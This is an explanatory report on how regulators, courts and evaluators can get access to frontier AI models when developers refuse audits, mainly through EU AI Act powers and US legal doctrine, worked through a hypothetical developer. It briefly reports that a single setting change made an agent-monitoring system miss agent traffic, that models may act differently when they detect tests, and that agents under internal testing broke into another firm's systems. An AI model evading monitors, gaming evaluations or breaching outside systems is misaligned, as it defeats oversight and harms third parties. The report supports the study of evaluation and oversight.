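# Regulator and court access to frontier AI evaluations when developers refuse an audit

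## What does it mean to refuse an audit, and what counts as a final decision?

A small number of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with hacking or biological weapons, and for unwanted behaviour such as deception. They also let some outsiders test the models, so far mostly by choice. Regulators, courts and research groups increasingly want more than the companies offer, including time with a model before its release, the company's own test results and sometimes a desk in its offices. When a developer refuses, the legal questions are whether anyone can compel it and how soon a court will hear the dispute. The timing depends on when there is a "final decision", because a court will ordinarily wait for one before reviewing what an authority or a lower court has done.

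### Evaluation, audit and embedded evaluation

In an evaluation, researchers typically give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). In an external evaluation, the testers do not work for the developer. Developers tend to treat external tests as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats them as additional evidence. On that view, a developer that refuses an audit deprives the public of a second opinion.

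An audit is an outside check of whether a developer follows its legal duties or its own safety framework, the document describing how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a demanding form of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The auditor has deep access to non-public information, verifies the developer's safety and security claims, and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that without such a check, companies are left to assess themselves.

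An auditor can work without testing a model, for example by reading internal records to check whether staff ran the tests that the developer's framework promises. Under the wording of Illinois's SB 315 quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must separately retain a third party every year to audit their compliance. A company could therefore give an auditor access to its files and still refuse to let a tester examine the model.

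The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for a workshop in January 2027, defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. The evaluation organisation METR ran the first embedded evaluation in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found, among other things, that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agent traffic, so that monitoring would probably miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a fair argument for giving outside evaluators this kind of access.

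### The levels of access

Northmere, a hypothetical California company that also sells its models in the European Union, has finished training a model called Tern and plans to release it in eight weeks. A group of outside testers asks for 20 business days with a version of Tern that has no safeguards, permission to train it further, and the logs of Northmere's own use of the model. Northmere offers five days on the ordinary customer interface and a summary of its in-house results. Whether this counts as a refusal depends on how the offer differs from the request.

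The table runs roughly from the least intrusive access to the most. It draws on the taxonomy in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) and adds source code, logs and staff. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which outside software sends prompts to a model and receives answers. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that a model uses to compute its answers.

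| Access | What an outsider can do | What the developer fears |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Read the developer's own account of its tests | Little, since it chose the contents |
| Internal test results | Compare that account with the methods, full results and transcripts | Leaks of hazardous details in the transcripts |
| Ordinary API | Send prompts as a customer would, behind the same filters and usage limits | Early disclosure of an unreleased product |
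| API without safeguards | Query a version that lacks refusal training or filters, and see abilities that these hide | Misuse by an evaluator |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data, which can bring out hidden behaviour | Leaks of methods for defeating safeguards |
| Source code | Read the software that runs, filters or monitors the model | Copying by competitors |
| Weights | Examine and alter the model's internal workings | Theft of the model itself |
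| Logs and staff | See how the company uses and supervises the model, and question the people responsible | Exposure of secrets outside the scope of the test |

Researchers often sort access to a model into black-box (prompts and answers only), grey-box (some of the internals) and white-box (all of the internals). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation and other information about how the developer built and deployed the system. The paper also describes an arrangement in which the evaluator can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This matters in disputes about secrecy because an auditor can demand to examine the weights without demanding a copy of them.

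A higher level of access also does not always include the lower ones. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, spent six days inside OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's agents had broken into another firm's systems. They could ask OpenAI about its data and request more transcripts. But they could not query the model involved, according to Charnock and colleagues' work on embedded assessments.

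Access also includes the time evaluators are given. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers may sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In 2025, external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to the access taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, and they mostly find obvious weaknesses.

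How deep the access should go is less settled. The Code calls for "appropriate" or adequate access, and the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025) gives examples that include a model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation organisation, gives a newer reason for access to a model's internals. A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, and its written reasoning does not always reveal this, so good behaviour in a black-box test may prove little about its behaviour elsewhere. Apollo sells or supplies such evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the technical point does not depend on that interest.

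### Four kinds of refusal, and who hears them

Who requests an audit matters as much as what they request. An independent evaluator such as METR has only the rights in its contract. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release by agreement with developers, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that the developers then fixed. A regulator such as the European Commission can issue legally binding demands, as can an attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state or the federal government. A party to a lawsuit has no such power but can ask the judge to issue an order.

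Declining a voluntary request breaks no law. Developers often agree to such requests: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which METR says involved more non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier engagements. Sometimes it is unclear whether a developer has refused. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model and still had no access, while OpenAI had offered a model of its own accord. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission's spokesman avoided the question when a journalist asked whether it had requested access to Mythos. If it had not, there was no request for Anthropic to refuse. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models began only on 2 August.

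Ignoring a legal demand is different, because the recipient already has a duty to answer. On 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act, some of them about security and independent external evaluation. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests cover documents and answers; access to the model itself requires a further step. The nearest US equivalent is the investigative subpoena, which an agency or attorney general can issue before any lawsuit. The issuer usually must get a judge to order compliance before the recipient faces a penalty.

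Disobeying a court order is even more serious, because the judge has already considered the company's objections or given it the chance to raise them. The usual sanction in the United States is contempt, a penalty for the disobedience itself, regardless of the merits of the underlying case. Courts can also order a company to hand over work that an outsider did for it in confidence. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues cite this precedent when discussing why developers may hesitate to invite evaluators in.

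Offering access so restricted that the test proves little can also amount to refusal, and Northmere may have offered access of this kind. Five days on the customer API could be enough to learn whether Tern's filters stop a clumsy request for help with a cyberattack, but not what Tern can do once someone defeats the filters, which was the testers' question. The sensible measure is whether the access could answer the question that prompted the request. *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*, a forum post from the time of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, made a similar complaint that outside testers had received only a model with its safety training in place and no permission to fine-tune it.

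A tester may see a great deal but be free to publish little of it. Reuters reports in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that it saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluation organisations on 16 November 2026, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, welcomes the programme but judges that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets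 the minimum at the access a company's highly privileged employees have, with exceptions for customers' data.

OpenAI's programme gives partial access, so calling it a refusal would be a stretch. But most disagreements are likely to arise over partial access, and there is no settled procedure for resolving them. The European Commission's questions to experts for its workshop include how to handle disputes over the scope of an embedded evaluation.

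### Why courts wait, and why that is awkward here

Most legal systems make the parties to a dispute wait for a final decision before they can appeal. A judge may issue dozens of orders in one lawsuit, on deadlines, documents and witnesses. If the loser could appeal each one immediately, in what lawyers call piecemeal appeals, the case would stop and start for years, and a rich litigant could exhaust a poor one through delay alone. The higher court would also have to rule on an incomplete record, perhaps unnecessarily, since a party that loses a dispute over documents may still win the case. Similar reasoning protects regulators from early court review, since an authority that is still asking questions has not yet made a decision and may end up taking no action.

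All this assumes that a higher court can repair a wrong order at the end of the case, which it often cannot do when the order gives access to a model. If a judge wrongly orders Northmere to reveal how Tern's filters work, an appeal court can overturn the order a year later, but it cannot make the testers forget what they read. Access can also reveal secrets less directly. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its output could work out details of its size and architecture.

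Delay also harms the side seeking the audit. The testers want 20 of the 40 business days in Northmere's eight weeks before release, so a dispute lasting more than four weeks leaves too little time for the test. They can still examine Tern after release, and may learn a lot, but Northmere will have made its release decision without the results. A model can also cause harm before release. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents running in an internal test compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

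The developer wants a court ruling before it complies, while the regulator wants compliance first. The strength of each claim depends on the access requested. If the testers query Tern through an API, its weights stay on Northmere's servers and the loss from a mistaken order is probably modest, but the loss could be larger if Northmere has to hand over a copy of the weights. For the regulator, a month's delay may defeat a test before release but do no harm to a request for records that will still exist next year. A court could reasonably ask which kind of access is at stake before departing from the usual timetable. This is an inference from general principles, as courts have so far said very little about model access.

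### Three meanings of "final decision"

In US law, an agency's decision is "final agency action" when the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. A staff letter asking Northmere for access to Tern is not final, but an order at the end of the agency's proceedings that finds a violation and imposes a penalty is final.

In a US lawsuit, the final decision is normally the judgment that ends the case. Suppose a customer sues Northmere over harm from an earlier model, and the judge orders the company to let the customer's expert test the model. Northmere must obey, but the order is not final because the claim for damages remains open. With a few narrow exceptions, Northmere cannot appeal the order until the court enters judgment on that claim.

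Under EU law, an act is open to challenge if it has binding legal effects of its own, and such an act can come well before the end of a procedure. An invitation from the Commission to discuss access has no such effects, so Northmere could not challenge it. An access decision under Article 92(3) of the AI Act, which requires a provider to open its model for evaluation, would bind Northmere before any testing began. Under the ordinary rule, the company could then go to court immediately and might argue, among other things, that Tern is not yet on the European market.

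The EU's courts may therefore be able to review an order to give access to a model immediately, while a similar order in an American damages suit waits years for review. Whether an order counts as final also varies within the United States. When an agency goes to court solely to enforce an investigative subpoena, the judge's order to comply ends that case, so federal courts generally treat it as final even if the investigation has barely started.

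## What can be done when access is only voluntary?

### Testing agreements with governments

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test a model only if its developer agrees. CAISI, an office of the US Department of Commerce, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The companies agreed to let the government evaluate models before and after release. They often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Northmere's testers wanted this kind of access. By the time of the May agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The agreements also provide for "voluntary"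 product improvements, according to InfoCom's *Η αμερικανική κυβέρνηση θα αξιολογεί νέα μοντέλα AI* (2026), so a company decides for itself whether to fix a flaw that CAISI finds.

A developer that voluntarily gives an institute access to one model can still withhold the next. The UK institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. But Anthropic did not give it the later Mythos 5.1, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The institute has no statutory power to demand access.

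No statute penalises a company for withdrawing from either institute's tests, though withdrawal may have political consequences. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026). The White House decided to keep the framework secret, and advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the consultant De Mooy (2026) finds no legal basis for the process. She attributes companies' compliance to government pressure and to their probable calculation that resisting would hurt them more, though her account of their motives is partly conjecture. She also notes that during the same weeks an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier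 models for nineteen days. A developer that is free to refuse a test may still need the same government's permission to sell its model abroad.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Amodei and Altman made their promises to the public. A company that broke such a promise would face embarrassment and perhaps angry employees, but evaluators would have no signed document to rely on.

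The details released later were less generous. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two firms already run a joint business group. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire also set limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, and Transluce sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

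Within three weeks, one of these arrangements was in dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the promised access and had interpreted the evaluation as covering only one part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that talks were continuing. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, adds that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI broke its agreement or Apollo had hoped for a broader one.

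The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, contains a more formal promise. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, in which each company undertakes to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. A committee of independent directors receives the auditor's reports. The clause covers the company's controls and does not require a test of what the model can do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method. Northmere could therefore sign the Accord, turn away the testers who want 20 days with Tern, and still comply by hiring a more accommodating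 firm.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A signatory that dropped its auditor would owe no penalty. The text could still matter in a negligence suit, because American courts accept industry practice as evidence, though not proof, of what reasonable care requires. Someone harmed by an unaudited model could quote to a jury the signatories' statement that these controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone".

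### How the EU got access to Mythos

The European Commission's talks with Anthropic show that getting a developer's consent can be slow. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and restricted it to vetted organisations, mostly American companies, to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer but could not yet say whether the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the AI Office or another department would use it. After four or five meetings with Anthropic, he could report only "good exchanges" and told journalists it was too early to speculate about access, according to The Decoder.

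Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, after Commission officials had lobbied for it, but the terms took much longer to settle. ENISA confirmed the offer but said that the conditions were still under discussion, including how far Anthropic could see into European systems while the agency used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, which relays the Financial Times. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reported in early June that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model, and that the Commission had taken the matter up with Washington. The White House then restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, before relaxing the restrictions. The EU did not get access until three months after Mint's headline.

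On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had had the model for three months by then, and ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

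There is little evidence that the AI Act led to the access, although the Commission's compulsory powers over such models began on 2 August, between the offer and the access. Bloomberg attributes the delay to disagreement over the type and scope of access and to the American restrictions, and ENISA is a cybersecurity agency that does not enforce the Act. Access also depended on the US government, so it would be unfair to call the whole delay a refusal by Anthropic. More than three months passed between offer and access, and at that pace Northmere would have released Tern long before the testers could open it.

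### What a refused evaluator can claim

An evaluator with a signed agreement can sue for breach of contract, but it must show that the developer promised the access it withheld. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI's terms limit Apollo to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and allow the company to withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. A lawsuit over the December dispute would probably depend on how a judge interpreted those limits and exceptions.

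Even a successful claim might achieve little. American and English courts normally award money for a broken contract, and an evaluator denied access to a model can seldom prove that it lost much. A judge may order the developer to perform its promise when money is an inadequate remedy, but courts dislike supervising months of cooperation between parties in a dispute. The model might also be obsolete by the time the court rules.

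Testers who rely on a chief executive's public pledge are in a weaker position, because a contract requires an exchange and they gave nothing in return. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, US courts sometimes enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. If Northmere had promised a research group desks in its offices, and the group had hired six people as a result, the group might recover some of what it paid them. But the promise must be reasonably clear. "Employee-like access" doesn't specify which employee's access the evaluator would get, and a junior engineer may see far less than the head of safety.

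State frontier AI laws do not give outside testers a way to sue for access. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and New York's RAISE Act also leaves enforcement to public authorities. California lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but an outside tester whom Northmere turned away is not its employee. The testers can send their evidence to the attorney general, who decides whether to act.

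A developer takes a greater legal risk if it advertises testing that it did not allow. Suppose Northmere's launch page claims that independent experts "thoroughly tested" Tern before release, when they had only five days on the customer interface. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A business choosing a model for its hospital clients could well care whether anyone had tested it properly. A vaguer claim, such as "we work with independent evaluators", would be harder to challenge because it may be literally true.

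Private parties cannot sue under the FTC's statute, but some could sue under other laws. A competitor that lost sales because of Northmere's false advertising could sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. Customers could sue under state consumer law, though in California they must have lost money or property because of Northmere's claim. The testers have a plausible case mainly if Northmere used their name in a way that suggested their endorsement. The usual remedy in these suits would be a corrected advertisement or money. None would normally give the testers more time with Tern, although the threat of a suit might persuade Northmere to describe the testing honestly.

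### Complaints and alerts in the European Union

Article 89(2) of the EU AI Act lets a downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model, complain to the European Commission that the model's provider has broken the Act. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the complainant cannot file anonymously and must explain why it qualifies and give a reasoned case, with supporting evidence where possible. A Dutch firm that sells medical software running on one of Northmere's models could file such a complaint, but Northmere's testers could not unless they also sold a product built on one of those models.

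The complaint must also identify a breach. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but it gives no particular outsider a right to do the testing. The Dutch firm would do better to argue that Northmere had not evaluated its model adequately, and to cite the testers it turned away as evidence. The general complaints tool on the Commission's website does not cover these duties. People professionally connected to a provider, including contractors, can use a separate whistleblower tool, which allows anonymity. An embedded evaluator might qualify, though its confidentiality agreement would raise difficult questions.

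The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, has a more direct influence. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission may then use its powers to request information or evaluate the model. Testers who have been refused access have no right to make the panel act, but nothing in Article 90 stops them from sending it their findings. The results of five days of tests that exposed one serious weakness in Tern would make a better submission than a complaint about how the developer treated the testers.

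The Commission makes the final decision in both procedures. The Act does not require it to open an investigation after a complaint, and Article 90 provides only that it "may" use its powers after an alert.

### Why courts rarely order a regulator to investigate

If the regulator does nothing, the testers might ask a court to make it act. In the United States the main obstacle is *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision. Prisoners sentenced to die by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for executions. The agency declined, and the Court held that judges presumptively cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency can usually weigh its resources, chances of success and other priorities better than a court can. It added that an agency uses no coercive power against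 anyone when it declines to act, so a court has less to protect against.

Congress can overcome the presumption by writing a statute that tells the agency when it must enforce. The Court also left open whether the presumption applies when an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its legal responsibilities. Neither exception is likely to help Northmere's testers. If they asked the FTC to investigate the launch page and the agency chose to spend its time on fraud against pensioners instead, a court would almost certainly let that decision stand.

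*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) deals with a related claim, that an agency has failed to perform a duty. Environmental groups sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land that Congress had told it to preserve as possible wilderness. The Supreme Court ruled that a court can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. The claim failed because the Bureau had to protect the land but had wide discretion about how to do it.

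A suit demanding that CAISI examine Tern would fail the same test, because CAISI's testing depends on agreements and no statute requires it to test any particular model. If Congress ordered an agency to test every model above a certain size within 30 days of notice, a court could compel the agency to do the testing but could not dictate its conclusion. The two cases concern federal agencies, but state courts are usually just as reluctant to tell an attorney general whom to investigate.

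Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows an action against an EU institution for failure to act. The applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the applicant has another two months to sue. A refusal counts as a position and normally ends the claim, even though the institution has not done what the applicant asked. The applicant may then try to challenge the refusal under the separate rules on annulment.

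Private applicants must also show that the institution failed to adopt a binding act that would be addressed to them or would concern them directly and individually. An access decision would be addressed to Northmere, and the testers would struggle to show that it concerned them individually. In *Star Fruit* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that individuals cannot require the Commission to start proceedings against a member state, because the Commission has discretion over whether to do so.

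Complainants have stronger rights under competition law. In *Automec* (1992), the EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, accepted that the Commission may set priorities and need not investigate every complaint. But the Commission must examine each complaint carefully and give reasons if it rejects one, and a court can review the rejection. The Dutch software firm could argue that Article 89(2) gives it similar rights, because a right to complain would be of little use if the Commission could ignore the complaint. But competition law has detailed rules on how the Commission must treat complainants, while Article 89(2) establishes only the right to complain. The analogy seems reasonable as an argument that the Commission must give a reasoned reply, but much weaker as an argument that it can be ordered to investigate.

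### Writing refusals into the agreement

Courts offer evaluators little help when a developer refuses access, so the terms an evaluator negotiates before starting matter a great deal. Three proposals from autumn 2026 set out minimum terms. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, would entitle evaluators to any further material they request. A developer could refuse only on specific grounds, which it would have to explain to the evaluators. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including the limits on what they could establish. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, eventually to a government body.

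The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, signed by more than 100 people, asks evaluators to disclose the nature of their access and the wider terms of the evaluation. It also asks companies to let evaluators speak to the board without a filter, and to protect them from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report. Protection from retaliation is hard to guarantee, because a company can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this criticism of AEF-1, the Forum's earlier and more detailed standard, arguing that it cannot stop the prospect of future access from shaping a current evaluation. An evaluator that depends on repeat invitations has a reason to describe a company's refusal politely or leave it out of the report.

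Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts from the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify in public. One advantage is that missing access shows up as a claim the evaluator could not confirm. Similarly, under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo's reports will list questions it could not assess, and it may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something an employee had told Apollo, according to thezvi. The nonprofit Nightingale already expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion, as Infobae notes. Such a report would disappoint a reader trying to judge OpenAI's models, but it would still be more useful than a favourable one based on too little evidence.

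The European Commission has asked experts whether embedded evaluators should be free to publish the "access granted and refused". Evaluators could do this well with a simple log that records, for each refusal, what they asked for and when, the developer's reason, and the question that remained unanswered. If the details were sensitive, the public version could give only the type of access and the general ground for refusing it. In Northmere's case, one entry might record a request to fine-tune Tern, a refusal on security grounds, and no finding on whether further training could remove its safeguards. A downstream provider could attach that entry to a complaint, and the FTC could compare it with the launch page. In the December dispute, such a log would have shown which request, if any, OpenAI had turned down.

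## What can the European Commission demand, and what follows a refusal?

The testing institutes in London and Washington depend on consent, but the European Commission can order a company to open a general-purpose AI model for evaluation and fine it for refusing. The EU AI Act covers every provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Northmere already sells models in Europe, so the Act covers it even though it is based in California. Providers had to comply with the rules from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only a year later, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

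The strictest duties fall on providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). We assume Northmere's models, including Tern, are above that line.

### Requests for information

The Commission normally begins by asking for documents and answers. *Article 91* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated edition of July 2026, lets it demand the documentation that providers must keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. For a model with systemic risk, that could include the full results of Northmere's own tests for dangerous abilities, not just the summary the company offered the outside testers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a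 request if the panel needs the information for its own work. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

The heading of the first requests has caused some confusion. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer one made by formal decision. The AI Act draws the same distinction for AI systems, the finished products built on models, but Article 91 does not draw it for models. Under that article, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and a separate article makes failure to comply punishable. A company that ignored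 the letter because of its heading could argue that it had been misled, but it would be taking a considerable risk.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request, including a request for access to a model or for corrective measures. Before an access request, the dialogue is meant to inform the AI Office about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. The AI Office decides whether to hold these talks, so Northmere cannot insist on them or refuse access because they never took place. If the AI Office offers them, Northmere should probably accept, since they are its best opportunity to propose a narrower test that would still answer the Commission's questions.

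### When the Commission can evaluate a model

Article 92 allows an evaluation on either of two grounds. The AI Office may test a model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's approval.

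The Commission's ground for an evaluation affects what a provider can do to avoid one. If the Commission is checking compliance, Northmere can try to keep evaluators out by answering the request for information thoroughly, and a vague or late answer makes an evaluation more likely. Thorough answers protect it much less if the Commission is investigating systemic risk, because that ground does not depend on a failed request for information. If the outside testers found a serious weakness in one of Northmere's models and persuaded the scientific panel to issue an alert, the AI Office could move to an evaluation without sending Northmere a request first. The words "in particular" suggest that it could act even without an alert, although it would still have to give reasons.

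### What an access decision can require

Under Article 92, the Commission can request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for failing to provide access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It was adopted on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

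Article 2 of the regulation requires the access decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and the time limit. The decision may also set minimum levels of performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it can process in a given time). Without these minimums, a provider could formally grant access but make it nearly useless. A test of 100,000 prompts takes an hour and 40 minutes at 1,000 prompts a minute, but almost seven days at ten a minute.

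The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Within that limit, the regulation lists:

- access through an API, and internal access;
- access to source code and to model weights;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- access to inspect and modify the system's state while the evaluator interacts with the model.

The last item would presumably let an evaluator change some of a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and see how its answer changes. The regulation adds that access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and may go beyond that. The Commission can order this kind of access, which developers have been negotiating with embedded evaluators since September 2026.

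Providers must also ensure that technical or other constraints do not "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Northmere offered the outside testers five days on the customer API. That would probably fail this test if the Commission wanted to know what Tern could do without its filters. The regulation does not specifically mention access to versions without safeguards or permission to train a model further, but its words about employee access appear to cover both if Northmere's own researchers have them. A minor inconvenience, such as a security check before each session, would not count as a material obstacle.

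The logs of how Northmere's staff use Tern are harder to classify. Article 2 covers access to the model, and a record of past use is more naturally a document, so the Commission would be safer requesting the logs under Article 91. It could send that request alongside the access decision.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could record the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. If Northmere could read the test prompts, it could train its next model to pass them, or work out what the Commission suspected. But switching off all logging would make it harder for the company to detect theft of its weights, so the Commission could reasonably accept logs that recorded who connected and when, but not what they typed. ENISA had to negotiate a similar point with Anthropic over Mythos, but in an evaluation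 under Article 92 the Commission can settle it in its decision.

A provider might object that the regulation goes further than the Act allows. Article 92 refers to access to the model, and an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a power but cannot enlarge it. The objection looks weak when applied to the weights, which are literally the model, and to the tools needed to run it. It would be stronger if the Commission relied on the phrase about employees to demand general access to the company's internal systems. Whether a court would hear the objection before the testing starts depends on the EU rules for challenging the Commission's acts.

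### Who carries out the evaluation

The AI Office can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It may find experts through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's procurement procedure. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any evaluation work the expert has done for the Commission, and any contract with the provider concerned "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months.

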